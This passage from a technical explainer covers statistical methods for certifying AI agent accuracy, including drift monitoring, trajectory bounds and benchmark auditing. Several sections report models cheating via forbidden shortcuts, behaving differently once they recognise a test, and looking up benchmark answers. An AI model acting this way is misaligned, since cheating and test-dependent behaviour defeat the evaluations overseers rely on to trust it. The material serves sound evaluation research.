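The company could use the agent's confidence instead of modelling the inputs. Garg and colleagues propose average thresholded confidence, which uses labelled data to choose a confidence threshold so that the share of inputs below it equals the agent's error rate. The share of new inputs below that threshold is then the estimated error rate. The method assumes that this share continues to match the error rate on new data, but not that the inputs below the threshold are the ones the agent gets wrong.

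Their confidence scores come from the model's internal probabilities, but agreement between runs can be used instead. In the earlier example with 200 labelled tickets, the agent was wrong on 30. Fewer than six of ten runs agreed on 20 tickets, and exactly six agreed on another 16. To match the 30 errors, the company counts all of the 20 and 10/16 (0.625) of the 16. Suppose that among the new tickets, fewer than six runs agree on 12% and exactly six agree on 16%. The estimated error rate is then 12% + 0.625 × 16% = 22%, up from 15% on the labelled tickets.

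Garg and colleagues tested the method mostly on image classifiers. Its best version was off by an average of 0.8 to 4.9 percentage points for eleven of twelve shifts, such as blurred photos or a newly collected set of test images, and by 7.1 points for the twelfth, which used online comments. A rival method, which takes the rate of disagreement between two separately trained models as the error rate, was off by 4.8 to 24.4 points. But when the new photos showed subtypes that were missing from training, Garg and colleagues' method was off by 6.6 to 18.3 points. A company without labels would not know if its estimate was off by 18 points, which is too much for nearly any purpose.

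These estimates have no confidence level, so they cannot replace a certificate. *MANO* and *Leveraging Gradients for Unsupervised Accuracy Estimation under Distribution Shift* (Xie, Odonnat and colleagues, 2024) describe newer scores that track accuracy, but computing them requires a model's raw output scores or gradients, which black-box access does not provide.

### Testing for a drop in accuracy

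The company may not need to know the new accuracy exactly. It may be enough to rule out a large drop. Pouget, Yaghini and colleagues (2025), in *Suitability Filter*, turn this into a statistical test with four steps:

1. Choose signals that may predict whether an answer is right, such as the model's confidence. Any signal that the user can compute for a single input will do, so the company could use agreement.
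2. On one set of labelled old inputs, fit a model that turns the signals into a probability that the answer is right.
3. Average these probabilities over a second set of old inputs and over the new, unlabelled ones.
4. Test whether the new average is lower than the old one by more than a margin m.

The test assumes that accuracy has dropped by more than m. The filter returns "suitable" if the data refute this assumption and "inconclusive" otherwise. With too few new tickets, it therefore returns "inconclusive" rather than wrongly returning "suitable".

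A statistical test limits the chance of wrongly rejecting its starting assumption, here to 5%. But that limit applies to the average *estimated* probabilities. To extend it to actual accuracy, the user has to know how far the estimates are off on both the old and the new inputs, and adjust the margin to

$$m'=m+\delta_{\text{old}}-\delta_{\text{new}},$$

where δ is the average estimate minus the true accuracy. Suppose the company allows a drop of five points, and the average estimate falls from 88% to 86%. This looks fine. If the estimates are exact on old tickets but four points too high on new ones, the true accuracy is 82% and has dropped by six points. The adjusted margin is only one point, so the test correctly fails to give an all-clear.

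Nobody can know δ for the new inputs without labels on them. Pouget and colleagues state that the guarantee fails if δ is unknown, and propose occasionally labelling a small sample of the new data. This amounts to the bias correction from the previous section, with estimated probabilities in place of a judge's verdicts. A company with such a sample can use it to certify the agent directly, so the filter is most useful for deciding when to collect one.

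The experiments left the margin unadjusted, so the results show how the filter performs without its guarantee. Nearly 29,000 tests used satellite images and a margin of zero. In the roughly 8,400 tests where accuracy had fallen by more than three points, the filter never returned "suitable". It occasionally did when accuracy had fallen by less. Across all three datasets, the rate of the dangerous error, returning "suitable" despite a drop in accuracy, was at most 3.1% on average.

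This evidence is weaker than the number of tests suggests. The 29,000 tests reuse 46 batches of images and three trained models in different combinations, so there are only 138 cases in which accuracy could have fallen. The shifts were also the kind the filter is meant for, such as images from later years or other regions. Pouget and colleagues say that the filter does not handle label shift, and the refund example shows why it can't handle both kinds of shift.

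### When the agent itself changes

Even if the tickets stay the same, the replies can change if the company edits the prompt or adds a tool, or if the vendor updates the model. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) shows how much one update can matter. It tested two versions of Anthropic's Claude Fable in the same programming environment, which was designed to tempt a model into cheating. Fable 5.1 took the forbidden shortcut in 57% of runs and Fable 5.2 in 34%. The post describes its results as tentative because the work took only a couple of days.

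Changing the sampling settings can invalidate a deferral rule even if the agent's most frequent answer to each input stays the same. In the earlier example, the agent was wrong on 15% of tickets overall, but the company could certify an error rate of at most 10% on tickets where at least eight of ten runs agreed. If someone lowers the temperature to 0, nearly all runs will agree on every ticket, so the agent will answer almost every ticket and its error rate will be close to 15%.

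After a model update, the company can bound the loss in accuracy without new labels, because a right answer can become wrong only if it changes. The company runs the new version on the same 5,000 tickets and counts those whose most frequent answer differs from the one recorded before. If 200 differ, or 4%, accuracy on these tickets has dropped by at most four points, and the certified 83.6% becomes 79.6%. This holds only if the grouping does not merge different answers and the correct answers to the tickets have not changed.

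If 30% of the answers differ, the same argument gives only 53.6%, and the company needs labels again, but not 100 new ones. If its labels are reference answers, it can score the new version on the old calibration tickets straight away. If they are verdicts on the old version's answers, staff need to recheck only the tickets whose answer changed, about 30 of them. But if the company adjusted the prompt until the agent passed those 100 tickets, they are no longer a fair sample of the agent's performance, and the company has to draw new ones.

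### When other agents join the conversation

An agent that works with other agents reads their messages before it answers. *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction* (Hu and Su, 2026) tests how these messages affect a conformal guarantee. Hu and Su calibrated four small open models, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, on multiple-choice questions that each model answered alone. They then showed the models the same questions with an invented conversation in which other agents all gave the same wrong answer.

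Coverage fell from the target of 90% to about 74%. When the other agents all gave the right answer, or disagreed with each other, coverage rose slightly above 90%. With a separate cut-off for each model, coverage stayed at 90% for Gemma-9B but fell to 61% for Qwen-7B.

Coverage also fell further on some questions than the average showed. Hu and Su combined the four models into a single predictor and looked at a group of questions on which it had little confidence when answering alone. A user would have relied on the guarantee most for these questions, but coverage on them fell from 87% to 47%, while overall coverage was still about 76%.

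Reweighting the inputs can't fix this, because the model now produces different scores for the same questions. A question's weight is its share among the new questions divided by its share among the old ones. Here those shares are equal, so every weight is 1 and the weighted method returns the same cut-off as the ordinary one.

Reweighting the calibration set doesn't help even if the conversation counts as part of the input, so that the inputs do change, because the set contains no conversations with unanimous wrong answers to give more weight to. Hu and Su add that if someone chooses the messages deliberately, there is no fixed distribution of conversations from which to compute a weight. A company whose agents talk to each other in a stable, ordinary way can instead calibrate on recorded conversations.

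In the experiments, calibrating under the same conditions restored coverage to 90%, but the average prediction set grew from 2.4 to 3.1 of the four options. A system that acts only when the set contains a single answer could act on 3.6% of the questions, compared with 44.6% when the models answered alone with the original cut-off.

The study also shows that a cut-off calibrated for one model can be badly wrong for another. To reach 90% coverage, Llama-8B's sets had to include every option with a probability of at least 1.26%, while Mistral-7B's had to include options down to 0.0025%, a cut-off about 500 times lower. A company that replaces its model therefore can't rely on the old cut-off, even if both models are about equally accurate.

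### When the agent can tell a test from real use

Even if the company draws its calibration tickets at random, running them in a test environment can break exchangeability. An agent that recognises a test may behave differently, so its replies may not be exchangeable even though the tickets are.

Current models are fairly good at recognising tests. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, showed twelve models 746 transcripts and asked whether each came from an evaluation or from real use. Their AUROCs ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model in each company's family did best. This benchmark measures whether models can recognise tests when asked. They may not do so unprompted, or may not act on it when they do, so *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), a study of 37 open models, tests detection and changes in behavior separately.

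There is some evidence that models behave differently in tests than in real use. Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen of OpenAI tested whether six models respect warnings, and compared the results with similar situations from real programming sessions. According to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026), all six did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. In their written reasoning, the models mentioned being tested in 57.0% to 83.7% of test cases and 4.6% to 23.5% of real ones. A model succeeded 61.3% of the time when it correctly guessed what the test was about, but only 22.8% of the time when it thought it was supposed to resist malicious instructions. The test cases only roughly matched the real sessions, so part of the gap may have other causes.

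Claude Sonnet 4.5, by contrast, behaved "unusually well" once it had recognised a test, according to Anthropic's own report, quoted in Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested*. In peralice's experiment, adding one sentence that called the environment part of a benchmark cut Fable 5.2's rate of cheating from 34% to 7%, but Fable 5.1's only from 57% to 53%. Since the effect can go in either direction and varies between versions, the company cannot correct for it by subtracting a few points.

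Checking what a model writes for signs that it knows it is being tested helps only partly. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares how often a model mentions being tested during evaluations and in real traffic, but warns that a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that the internal activity of all six models it studied distinguished test prompts from real ones, but reading that activity requires access to the weights. Kumari reports in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* that Anthropic thinks its models may recognise tests more consistently than researchers believe.

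Most of this evidence concerns conduct, such as cheating and warnings. It does not show that a model gets more or fewer refund questions right when it suspects a test. The effect may well be small for plain questions and answers. It is a more serious concern for agents that take actions, because testing them usually requires simulated tools. Infobae reports that OpenAI found inconsistent replies from simulated tools can reveal a test even when the conversation itself is real.

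The company can avoid the problem by recording the agent's replies to all tickets in normal operation, then drawing 100 of those tickets at random for staff to check. Nothing distinguished those 100 tickets from the rest when the agent replied, so the replies are exchangeable whatever the agent suspected. If the certificate is about the most frequent of ten answers, the agent has to answer every live ticket ten times.

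### What the company can monitor without labels

Checking replies every week is expensive, so companies look for warning signs that need no labels. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025) describes the general approach of comparing the model's recent outputs with those from a reference period and raising an alarm if the difference exceeds a set limit.

Agreement between runs is a natural choice for the company to monitor. Suppose all ten runs agreed on 45% of the original 5,000 tickets, but on only 38% of the 1,000 tickets that arrived this week. The gap is about four times its standard error, so chance is unlikely to explain it. Something has changed, perhaps the tickets or the model, so staff should check a new random sample.

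The size of prediction sets can serve the same purpose. In Hu and Su's experiments, the share of sets with a single answer dropped from 44.6% to 9.2% when the other agents were all wrong, a change that a monitor would have detected immediately. With Mouzouni's rank scores, set size adds little information beyond agreement.

Changes in the inputs are the easiest to detect but the hardest to interpret. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) points out that tests for input drift don't measure the model's performance, so they also raise false alarms. For example, the company may receive thousands of simple questions about delivery dates in December. The inputs would look very different, but the agent's accuracy would probably have gone up.

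*Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) proposes a monitor meant to avoid such false alarms by using disagreement between models to respond only to harmful changes. The monitor is guaranteed to raise few false alarms and detect harmful changes reliably, but only under assumptions about the shift.

A harmful change can also go undetected, whichever statistic is used. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026), which deals with fraud detection, notes that input statistics cannot distinguish a harmless change in the mix of cases from a harmful change in what the correct answers are. It argues that combining statistics can still detect many failures but will miss others.

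The return-policy ticket is one of these. Suppose 6% of tickets ask about returns between 30 and 60 days after purchase, and the agent has been answering them correctly. When the limit changes but the help page does not, accuracy falls from, say, 90% to 84%. Every statistic the company computes from inputs and outputs stays the same, including the threshold estimate and the result of the suitability filter. Staff who knew the new limit and checked 20 random replies a week would have a 71% chance of finding at least one of these errors in the first week.

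## Agents that act over many steps

So far the company's agent has only written replies. Suppose it now handles refunds itself. It finds the order, checks the policy, works out the amount, pays the customer and sends a message. Its output is then a trajectory, meaning the full sequence of steps it takes on one task, and much of the procedure for single answers no longer works.

### Grouping, voting and side effects

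To hold a vote, the company has to decide when two runs have done the same thing. Two messages match if they mean the same thing. Whether two actions match also depends on their consequences in the particular task, as Lin and colleagues point out. It makes no difference whether the agent reads the policy before or after finding the order, but it matters whether it checks the customer's identity before or after paying. The company could group runs by their end state, such as who received how much money, but then a run that opened another customer's file would count as the same as one that didn't.

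Even with a good grouping, the company would have to hold the vote in a test copy of its systems and then carry out the winning plan in the real ones, which may have changed by then.

Side effects also complicate deferral. Lin and colleagues compare opening the wrong file, which is easy to reverse, with emailing the wrong person, which may be impossible to reverse. A 10% chance of failure may be acceptable for the first but not the second. A deferral rule therefore has to apply before an irreversible step, and a single threshold on the chance of failure may not be enough.

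Each step also depends on the earlier ones. If the agent picks the wrong order, it will probably get the amount wrong too. The steps of one run are neither independent nor exchangeable, so 100 runs of 20 steps count as 100 cases, not 2,000.

### Fifty steps at 99%

Suppose the company has certified that each of the agent's 50 steps is right 99% of the time. If step k fails with probability at most $\alpha_k$, all that follows for the whole task is the union bound

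$$P(\text{at least one step fails})\le\sum_{k=1}^{K}\alpha_k .$$

With 50 steps at 1% each, the sum is 50%, so the company can guarantee only that half of all tasks finish without a failed step. The actual rate is this low if no task has more than one failed step. It is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 60%, if failures at different steps are independent, and 99% if they always occur in the same tasks. The per-step certificates are the same in all three cases. To guarantee 90% for the task with the union bound, each step would have to be right 99.8% of the time.

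*Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents* (Li, 2026) shows that the product of the per-step success rates is a valid bound under a stronger condition. Each step must be right at least 99% of the time *given that all earlier steps were right*. The company can then guarantee 60% without assuming independence. Ordinary conformal prediction does not guarantee this condition, because its coverage is an average over all inputs, including those on which an earlier step failed.

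Both bounds also assume that a task succeeds whenever every step does. Pan and colleagues give a counterexample in which a maintenance assistant retrieves an outdated procedure, the language model presents it as current, and a technician follows it. The action is wrong, but no component seems to have failed when examined alone.

### Calibrated steps, uncalibrated task

Some agents state a confidence at each step. These confidences are calibrated if, for example, steps given 80% confidence succeed 80% of the time. Multiplying calibrated step confidences may not give a calibrated confidence for the whole task.

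Lin and colleagues show that this can fail with an example in which an agent takes two steps and one fair coin flip decides whether each step succeeds. In the first version, both steps succeed on heads and fail on tails. Each step succeeds half the time, so a stated confidence of 50% in each is perfectly calibrated. The product of the two confidences is 25%, but the task succeeds 50% of the time. In the second version, the first step succeeds only on heads and the second only on tails. The confidences are still perfectly calibrated and their product is 25%, but the task never succeeds.

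In general, if two steps succeed with probabilities p₁ and p₂ and their outcomes have correlation ρ, then

$$P(\text{both succeed})=p_1p_2+\rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)} .$$

If two steps each succeed 90% of the time, multiplying their success rates gives an 81% chance that both succeed. If their outcomes have a correlation of 0.5, the true chance is 85.5%, and across all possible correlations it ranges from 80% to 90%. The error from multiplying is small for two reliable steps but can become large over fifty.

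The counterexample depends on judging each step by its own local goal. Lin and colleagues also consider counting a step as right only if the agent can still complete the task afterwards. In the second version of the coin example, the first step would then always count as wrong, because success makes the next failure inevitable, so a confidence of 50% would no longer be calibrated. This removes the contradiction, but nobody can usually tell during a run whether the task is still achievable, and estimating that is as hard as the original problem.

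They also measured how step errors combine in ALFWorld, a simulated household where agents have up to 50 steps per task. They counted a step as right if it did not lengthen the remaining plan of a built-in expert. For the model Qwen3.5-9B, multiplying the success rates of the first 20 steps gives 49.0%, but 62.2% of runs had no wrong step up to that point. Errors tended to fall in the same runs, so assuming independence was too pessimistic here.

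Only 10% of the runs with a wrong step succeeded. In about 60% of them, the agent got back to where it had been before its first error, but undoing the damage usually used up the remaining steps. The figures also imply that roughly a fifth of the runs with no wrong step failed, presumably because a step that makes no progress still counts as right. Even exact step labels therefore did not perfectly predict whether the task would succeed.

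### Stated confidence against a step counter

Lin and colleagues also asked the agent after every step how likely it was to complete the task. They compared its estimates with those of a baseline that was fitted on labelled runs and used only the number of steps taken so far. The table gives the AUROC of each for predicting success, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Task and model | Stated confidence | Step count alone |
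|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, Qwen2.5-32B | 0.59 | 0.56 |
| ALFWorld, Qwen3.5-9B | 0.53 | 0.76 |
| ALFWorld, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.29 | 0.77 |

On HotpotQA, the difference could be due to chance. With Gemini 3.1 Pro on the same questions, stated confidence clearly ranked runs better than the step count, which was no better than guessing. On ALFWorld, the step count ranked runs much better than stated confidence, because failing runs tend to continue to the 50-step limit while successful ones finish early. Llama's confidence was worse than guessing there, since it was usually higher in runs that failed.

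All four combinations of model and task became overconfident towards the end of a run. On ALFWorld, Qwen3.5-9B's stated chance of success was about 12 points too low on average in the first ten steps and 42 points too high in the last ten, errors that partly cancel in an average over the whole run. A company that deferred when stated confidence was low would therefore get the fewest warnings late in a run, when the agent is most likely to be failing.

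Correcting the stated confidence with labels helped less than it seemed to. Llama's calibration error fell to nearly zero, but its corrected confidence was practically a constant 11%, the average success rate over all the points where the agent had stated its confidence. It therefore no longer gave any information about which runs would fail.

### A two-stage intrusion detector

Li tested per-stage guarantees on a system that detects network attacks. The first stage sorts traffic into five categories, such as normal traffic or a denial-of-service attack, and the second picks one of four variants of the attack. Each stage produces a conformal prediction set with a target coverage of 95%. By the union bound, both sets should contain the right label at least 90% of the time.

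Coverage of the whole trajectory averaged 92.7% across six open models and two datasets. One of the 12 combinations reached only 89.4%, which is consistent with the guarantee because the guarantee holds on average over calibration sets. Nearly all prediction sets contained one label or none, so most misses were empty sets, which the system could pass to an analyst.

The union bound is loose if the stages fail on the same inputs. For two stages, the exact failure rate is p₁ + p₂ − q, where p₁ and p₂ are now the failure rates of the stages and q is the rate at which both fail. Failures at the two stages had an average correlation of about 0.3. If each stage fails on 5% of inputs, that correlation gives a q of 1.7% and an overall failure rate of 8.3%, compared with 10% from the union bound.

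Li's valid extension to three stages adds the three failure rates and subtracts only the overlaps along a tree that links the stages, which here means two of the three pairs. Subtracting the overlap of every pair can make the system look far too safe. If all three stages fail on the same 5% of inputs, subtracting all three overlaps gives 15% − 15% = 0%, while subtracting two gives the true rate of 5%. Even exact knowledge of every pairwise overlap doesn't determine the system's failure rate. Li constructs two three-stage systems with the same stage failure rates and pairwise overlaps, one of which fails on 73% of inputs and the other on 96%.

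Anyone who can observe the whole chain can skip these calculations and count the inputs on which any stage failed. With 1,376 or 3,500 test inputs per dataset, this direct count gave an average upper bound of 8.6% on the failure rate, compared with 9.9% from combining separate bounds for each stage and their overlap. With 109 or 397 inputs, the direct bound was 12.4% and the union bound was 10%. These two figures are not directly comparable, because only the direct bound applies to the system as it was calibrated.

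On the dataset where failures overlapped most, the correlation between failures at the two stages was 0.51, whether the stages used the same model or different ones. The overlap therefore came from inputs that were hard at both stages, not from using the same model twice. Pan and colleagues cite other experiments in which agents built on the same model often failed together, and warn against multiplying the reliabilities of components.

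Li then calibrated the first stage on one dataset and tested it on traffic from the other. In all 12 tests, none of the 2,000 prediction sets contained the right label. The top label was still right up to 78% of the time, though only 0.6% in one test. The models had assigned their answers probabilities close to 100% on familiar traffic, so calibration set an extremely strict cut-off. For one model, a label needed a probability of at least 98.8% to be included, but on the new traffic the model never gave the right label more than 86.6%.

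A miscoverage of 100% would be less serious in practice than it sounds, because between 96% and 100% of the sets were empty and an operator would notice this immediately without any labels. Li could not test the second stage this way because the datasets contain different attack variants.

The company can't copy this method directly. The scores use the models' internal probabilities, which black-box access does not provide, and the calibration data need a correct label for every stage. An agent that chooses its own steps may not have a fixed list of stages to calibrate.

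### One label for the whole task

A simpler approach is to treat the whole task as one case with one success label. Staff read each run from beginning to end and mark it as a success if the outcome is right and no action was unacceptable. If 90 of 100 randomly chosen runs pass, the exact lower bound on the success rate is 83.6%, the same as for single replies, regardless of the number of steps in each run.

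Certifying whole tasks needs far fewer labels than certifying every step. To certify a 90% success rate with 95% confidence, the company needs 29 runs without a failure. To certify the same rate with a union bound over 50 steps, it would have to certify each step at 99.8%, with only a fiftieth of the 5% chance of error allowed for each. That takes 3,451 runs with no errors at any step. Counted as whole tasks, those same runs would certify a success rate of 99.9%.

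The calibration tasks must be exchangeable with the new ones, but the steps within a run can depend on each other in any way. The exact bound also requires the runs to be independent, so the company should reset its test system after each one. Otherwise, a refund paid in one run could change the account balance that the agent reads in the next.

Using one label per task also has drawbacks. Reading a whole run takes longer than reading a reply, and the label does not show which step caused a failure. The agent cannot use the certificate to decide when to stop in the middle of a run. Step labels are still useful for debugging and for deciding when to defer, but they are an inefficient way to certify the result.

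### At least one success among several attempts

A certificate for whole tasks may concern several attempts instead of one. Loaiza-Ganem, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conf-Gen*, extend conformal risk control to such cases and test it on WebVoyager, a set of web tasks such as reserving a hotel or finding a research paper. Their procedure works as follows:

1. The agent attempts the task, and a language model rates how much of it the agent has completed.
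2. If the best rating so far is above a threshold, the system stops. Otherwise, the agent tries again, up to a fixed maximum.
3. The user receives all the attempts made so far.

Calibration chooses the lowest threshold at which the share of calibration tasks whose list contains at least one successful attempt reaches the target, after a small correction for sample size. On a new task, the list contains a success with at least the target probability, on average over calibration sets. If the attempts cannot reach the target, the system must abstain to keep the formal guarantee, much like when M* is infinite in Mouzouni's method.

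A single attempt succeeded about 60% of the time. Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues could guarantee at least one success on more than 65% of tasks with fewer than two attempts on average, and on nearly 80% with more attempts. If every attempt at every task had an independent 60% chance of success, two attempts would already produce at least one success on 84% of tasks. The agent must therefore fail repeatedly on some tasks, just as language models repeat wrong answers to some questions.

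Someone still has to find the successful attempt in the list, so the guarantee does not mean that the agent completes 80% of tasks by itself. A judge model also decided what counted as a success, so strictly speaking the guarantee concerns that judge's approval. An agent that reserves a hotel three times has also caused a new problem, even if one reservation is right. Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues suggest simulating the attempts and letting the user choose a plan to carry out. This seems sensible for hotel bookings, where people can easily recognise a good plan, but less so for tasks where checking a plan is as hard as making one.

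### All k attempts succeed

For a fixed number of attempts k, researchers call the chance of at least one success pass@k. The chance that all k attempts at the same task succeed is pass^k. If $p_t$ is the agent's success rate on task t, then over T tasks

$$\text{pass@}k=\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left[1-(1-p_t)^k\right],\qquad \text{pass}^{\wedge}k=\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}p_t^{\,k}.$$

In the discussion of voting, agent A succeeds on 70% of runs of every task, while agent B always succeeds on 70% of tasks and always fails on the rest. All figures in the table are percentages.

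| Attempts | A: at least one | A: all | B: at least one | B: all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70 | 70 | 70 | 70 |
| 3 | 97.3 | 34.3 | 70 | 70 |
| 5 | 99.8 | 16.8 | 70 | 70 |

Agents A and B have the same average success rate, but A scores nearly perfectly on the first measure and very poorly on the second. The first measure suits tasks where someone can recognise a success and failed attempts do no harm. The second suits tasks that the agent must repeat without supervision, such as writing the same report every morning.

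On an ordinary day at the support desk, each customer brings a new task. The company then needs only the average success rate of single runs, since neither measure describes this situation. Each agent has a 16.8% chance of completing the tasks of five such customers.

The company can estimate pass^k from repeated runs by computing the chance that k of those runs, picked at random without replacement, all succeeded. If 8 of 10 runs on a task succeeded, this chance for k = 3 is 56/120, or 46.7%, which is an unbiased estimate of the chance that three new runs all succeed. Raising the observed success rate to the power k instead gives 0.8³ = 51.2%, and estimates made this way are too high on average. For a certificate, the company can run each calibration task three times, mark it as a success only if all three runs succeed, and compute the exact bound as usual.

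### Four dimensions of reliability

An average success rate also does not show whether an agent copes with faults or how much damage its failures cause. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) borrows four dimensions of reliability from fields such as aviation and nuclear power and measures them with twelve metrics.

| Dimension | What the metrics measure | Success labels needed? |
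|---|---|---|
| Consistency | whether repeated runs have the same outcome, actions, order of actions, and cost | only for the outcome |
| Robustness | how much accuracy falls after tool faults, format changes or rewording | yes |
| Predictability | whether stated confidence matches success and separates successes from failures | yes |
| Safety | how often the agent breaks rules, and how serious the violations are | no, but someone must judge the violations |

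Outcome consistency for one task is $(2\hat p-1)^2$, where $\hat p$ is the share of successful runs. An agent that succeeds on four of five runs scores 0.36, while one that always succeeds or always fails scores 1. Consistency alone is therefore no reason to trust an agent. In Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the least accurate agent completed 16.7% of tasks but ranked fifth of 15 agents in outcome consistency.

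Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The tasks came from GAIA, which tests general assistants, and τ-bench, which simulates customer service. They ran each agent five times per task, with the temperature set to zero where the model allowed it, but the outcomes still varied because of small differences in how servers carry out the computation.

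They conclude that reliability improved only slightly over 24 months while accuracy rose steadily. Agents often failed on tasks they had solved in another run. They tended to choose similar actions each time but in a different order, and their use of computing resources varied widely. Most coped well with tool faults, yet many did worse when someone merely reworded the instructions. Newer models' stated confidence matched their success rates better, but on GAIA it had not become noticeably better at separating successes from failures. Recent models also broke fewer rules. The most common violations on τ-bench were wrong charges and refunds, errors the company's refund agent could also make.

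The conclusion that reliability is improving slowly depends partly on how reliability is scored. Across the 15 agents, accuracy ranges from 16.7% to 80.0%, while the overall reliability score ranges only from 0.69 to 0.87. That score averages consistency, predictability and robustness, and nearly every agent does well on robustness, which leaves little room for improvement. Predictability alone ranges from 0.43 to 0.84. The case for slow progress is much stronger for consistency, which ranges from 0.69 to 0.84.

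The success labels also needed checking. The τ-bench results cover only 26 of the original 50 tasks because other researchers had found errors in the other 24. Princeton University reports that agents on GAIA could look up the correct answers in a file stored with the task or on public websites. Success would then be weak evidence that an agent can solve the task, and the team reports that it closed these routes before the final version.

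### What the company can measure without labels

Three of the twelve metrics need only the logs of repeated runs. They compare which actions the agent took, in what order, and how much time and money it used. The company could compute these metrics for every new task in a test environment and investigate when they change. Like agreement between replies, these metrics do not measure success. Rabanser and colleagues used a judge model for the two safety metrics, so those results depend on the judge's accuracy. The other seven metrics require success labels, as do pass@k and pass^k.

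Robustness is a partial exception. If success depends only on the end state, the company can count the tasks on which the agent reaches a different end state after the instructions are reworded, much as it counts changes after a model update. The number of successful tasks can't fall by more than this count.

A program can also check some of the agent's conduct without a judge. On every live run, it can check whether the agent verified the customer's identity before paying and whether the refund was larger than the original payment. The company can then count these violations across all its tasks instead of estimating them from 100 tasks. But the program cannot determine whether the customer was owed a refund.

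## Comparison with labelled benchmark evaluation

Companies often choose an agent by a simpler figure, its score on a public benchmark. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with an answer key or a program that checks the results. Someone else has already paid for the labels, so the score costs the company little or nothing.

### The same 100 labels spent two ways

Suppose each method gets 100 human labels. An industry group collects 100 support tickets from many firms and writes an answer key. The company has its staff check 100 tickets drawn at random from its own 5,000. These tickets form the calibration set, which is in effect a small private benchmark, so the arithmetic is the same for both tests. If the agent gets 90 right in each, both give an estimate of 90% and an exact lower bound of 83.6%, and dividing by 101 instead of 100 would turn either score into a reliability level.

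But the two figures describe different populations. In the earlier example, the agent gets 95% of routine tickets and 60% of hard ones right. A fifth of the company's tickets are hard, so it gets 88% of them right overall. If half of the industry group's tickets are hard, it will score about 77.5% there, and adding more items of the same kind will only make that estimate more precise. Accuracy measured on a random sample of 100 of the company's own tickets has a standard error of 3.2 points, so it will nearly always be closer to 88% than the benchmark score, which is 10.5 points off. A large benchmark that was only one point off would be a better guide than the sample. But the company can't find out how far off a benchmark is without labelling some of its own tickets.

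A benchmark evaluation ends with the score, whereas after calibration the company applies the procedure it tested to every new ticket, for example by voting over ten runs and deferring when fewer than eight agree. Calibration takes 1,000 runs and the remaining tickets take 49,000, compared with 100 runs for the benchmark.

| | Scoring a benchmark | Calibrating on the company's own inputs |
|---|---|---|
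| Labels needed | one per item, usually already available | about 100 new ones, and more after changes |
| Runs | one or more per item | K per calibration input, and K per new input if the agent votes |
| Claim licensed | success rate on these items, or on others like them | success rate on the inputs from which the sample came |
| Assumption | to say anything about the company's inputs: the agent does equally well on both | exchangeability, and correct verdicts by staff |
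| Typical failure | wrong keys, items the model has already seen, or a different mix of tasks | too few labels, or a change after calibration |

### What a shared benchmark adds

With a public benchmark, the company can compare dozens of agents without running any of them. To compare them on its own tickets, it would have to run each agent and, if its labels are verdicts, have staff check each agent's answers.

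Shared items also make comparisons more precise. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends computing the difference between two agents item by item, because agents tend to find the same items hard. If ρ is the correlation between their scores, the standard error of the difference is

$$SE_{\text{diff}}=\sqrt{SE_1^2+SE_2^2-2\rho\,SE_1SE_2}.$$

Suppose one agent scores 90% and another 88% on the same 1,000 items. If an evaluator ignores the correlation between their results, the standard error of the gap is 1.4 points, so the gap could easily be chance. An item-by-item comparison takes the correlation into account. If the first agent is right on 40 items that the second gets wrong, and the second is right on 20 that the first gets wrong, the standard error is only 0.8 points and chance is an unlikely explanation. To have an 80% chance of detecting such a gap, an evaluator needs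 about 1,170 items with the item-by-item comparison and about 3,840 without it. *evalci* (2026), which presents software for these calculations, warns that a two-point gap on a few thousand items is often within the noise.

With 100 of its own tickets, the company could not detect a two-point gap either way. It can use benchmark scores to choose an agent, then certify that agent on its own tickets. Because the choice does not depend on the calibration tickets, the exact bound needs no correction for the number of agents considered.

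People outside the project can also check a public benchmark's labels. *ATBench* (2026) reviewed all 1,000 of its recorded agent runs, each marked safe or unsafe, before release. The reviewers changed only five verdicts, but they corrected details such as the type of harm in 129 of about 500 unsafe runs. Nobody outside the company will review its 100 verdicts, so a second member of staff should recheck them without seeing the original verdicts.

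### Wrong answer keys

Many benchmarks have had less scrutiny. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (Wang, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026) reports an audit of 168 benchmarks by an AI agent, which found critical problems in more than 25.7% of the tasks it examined. These problems include ambiguous instructions and software conflicts as well as wrong answer keys, so the share of tasks with wrong keys is lower.

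Such errors often make agents look worse than they are. When Rabanser and colleagues left out τ-bench's faulty tasks, accuracy rose markedly. Stated confidence also matched success better, because an agent that is confident and right looks overconfident when the answer key is wrong. *ELT-Bench-Verified* (2026) describes correct database queries that were marked wrong because the reference data contained duplicated rows.

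One cause is that benchmark authors know the solution too well. According to *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026), the reference program usually comes from existing code, and the instructions leave out assumptions built into it. An agent may then follow the instructions and still fail. A company's staff can make the same mistake if they judge replies by an unwritten rule.

Other errors make agents look better than they are. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026) recounts a 2024 re-analysis of SWE-bench, a benchmark of programming tasks from real software projects. One agent's success rate fell from about 12.5% to about 4% after correction for leaked solutions and weak tests. An audit that examines only failed runs, such as the audit of 150 runs in *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026), cannot find these errors.

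Wrong answer keys can also change which agent ranks first. *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* (2026) cites an audit of database questions in which correcting the questions and reference queries changed the ranking of methods.

### Items the model has already seen

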